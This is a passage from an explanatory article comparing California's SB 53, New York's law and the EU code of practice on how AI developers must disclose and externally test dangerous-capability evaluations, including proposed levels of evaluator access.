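California prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that redacts its public report must also describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the public report with the original later, though ordinary readers could not.

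But a summary can satisfy SB 53 and still omit much of what STREAM recommends. The law does not require a developer to state how many questions a test had, print an example or compare the model with human experts. It requires developers to disclose the role of any outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

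The EU code goes further on outside testing, generally expecting developers of the most advanced models to bring in independent evaluators and give them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice, and propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model prompts and read its replies. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings, and the highest gives evaluators full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The highest level would suit a model far more capable than its predecessors, or a release decision that depends on the evaluators' results.

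The code also gives the EU's AI Office much more information than the public gets. A developer's full report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. If a test had as many faulty questions as FrontierMath did, five random samples would include at least one faulty question about 93% of the time, but the office would still need someone with the expertise to recognize the fault.
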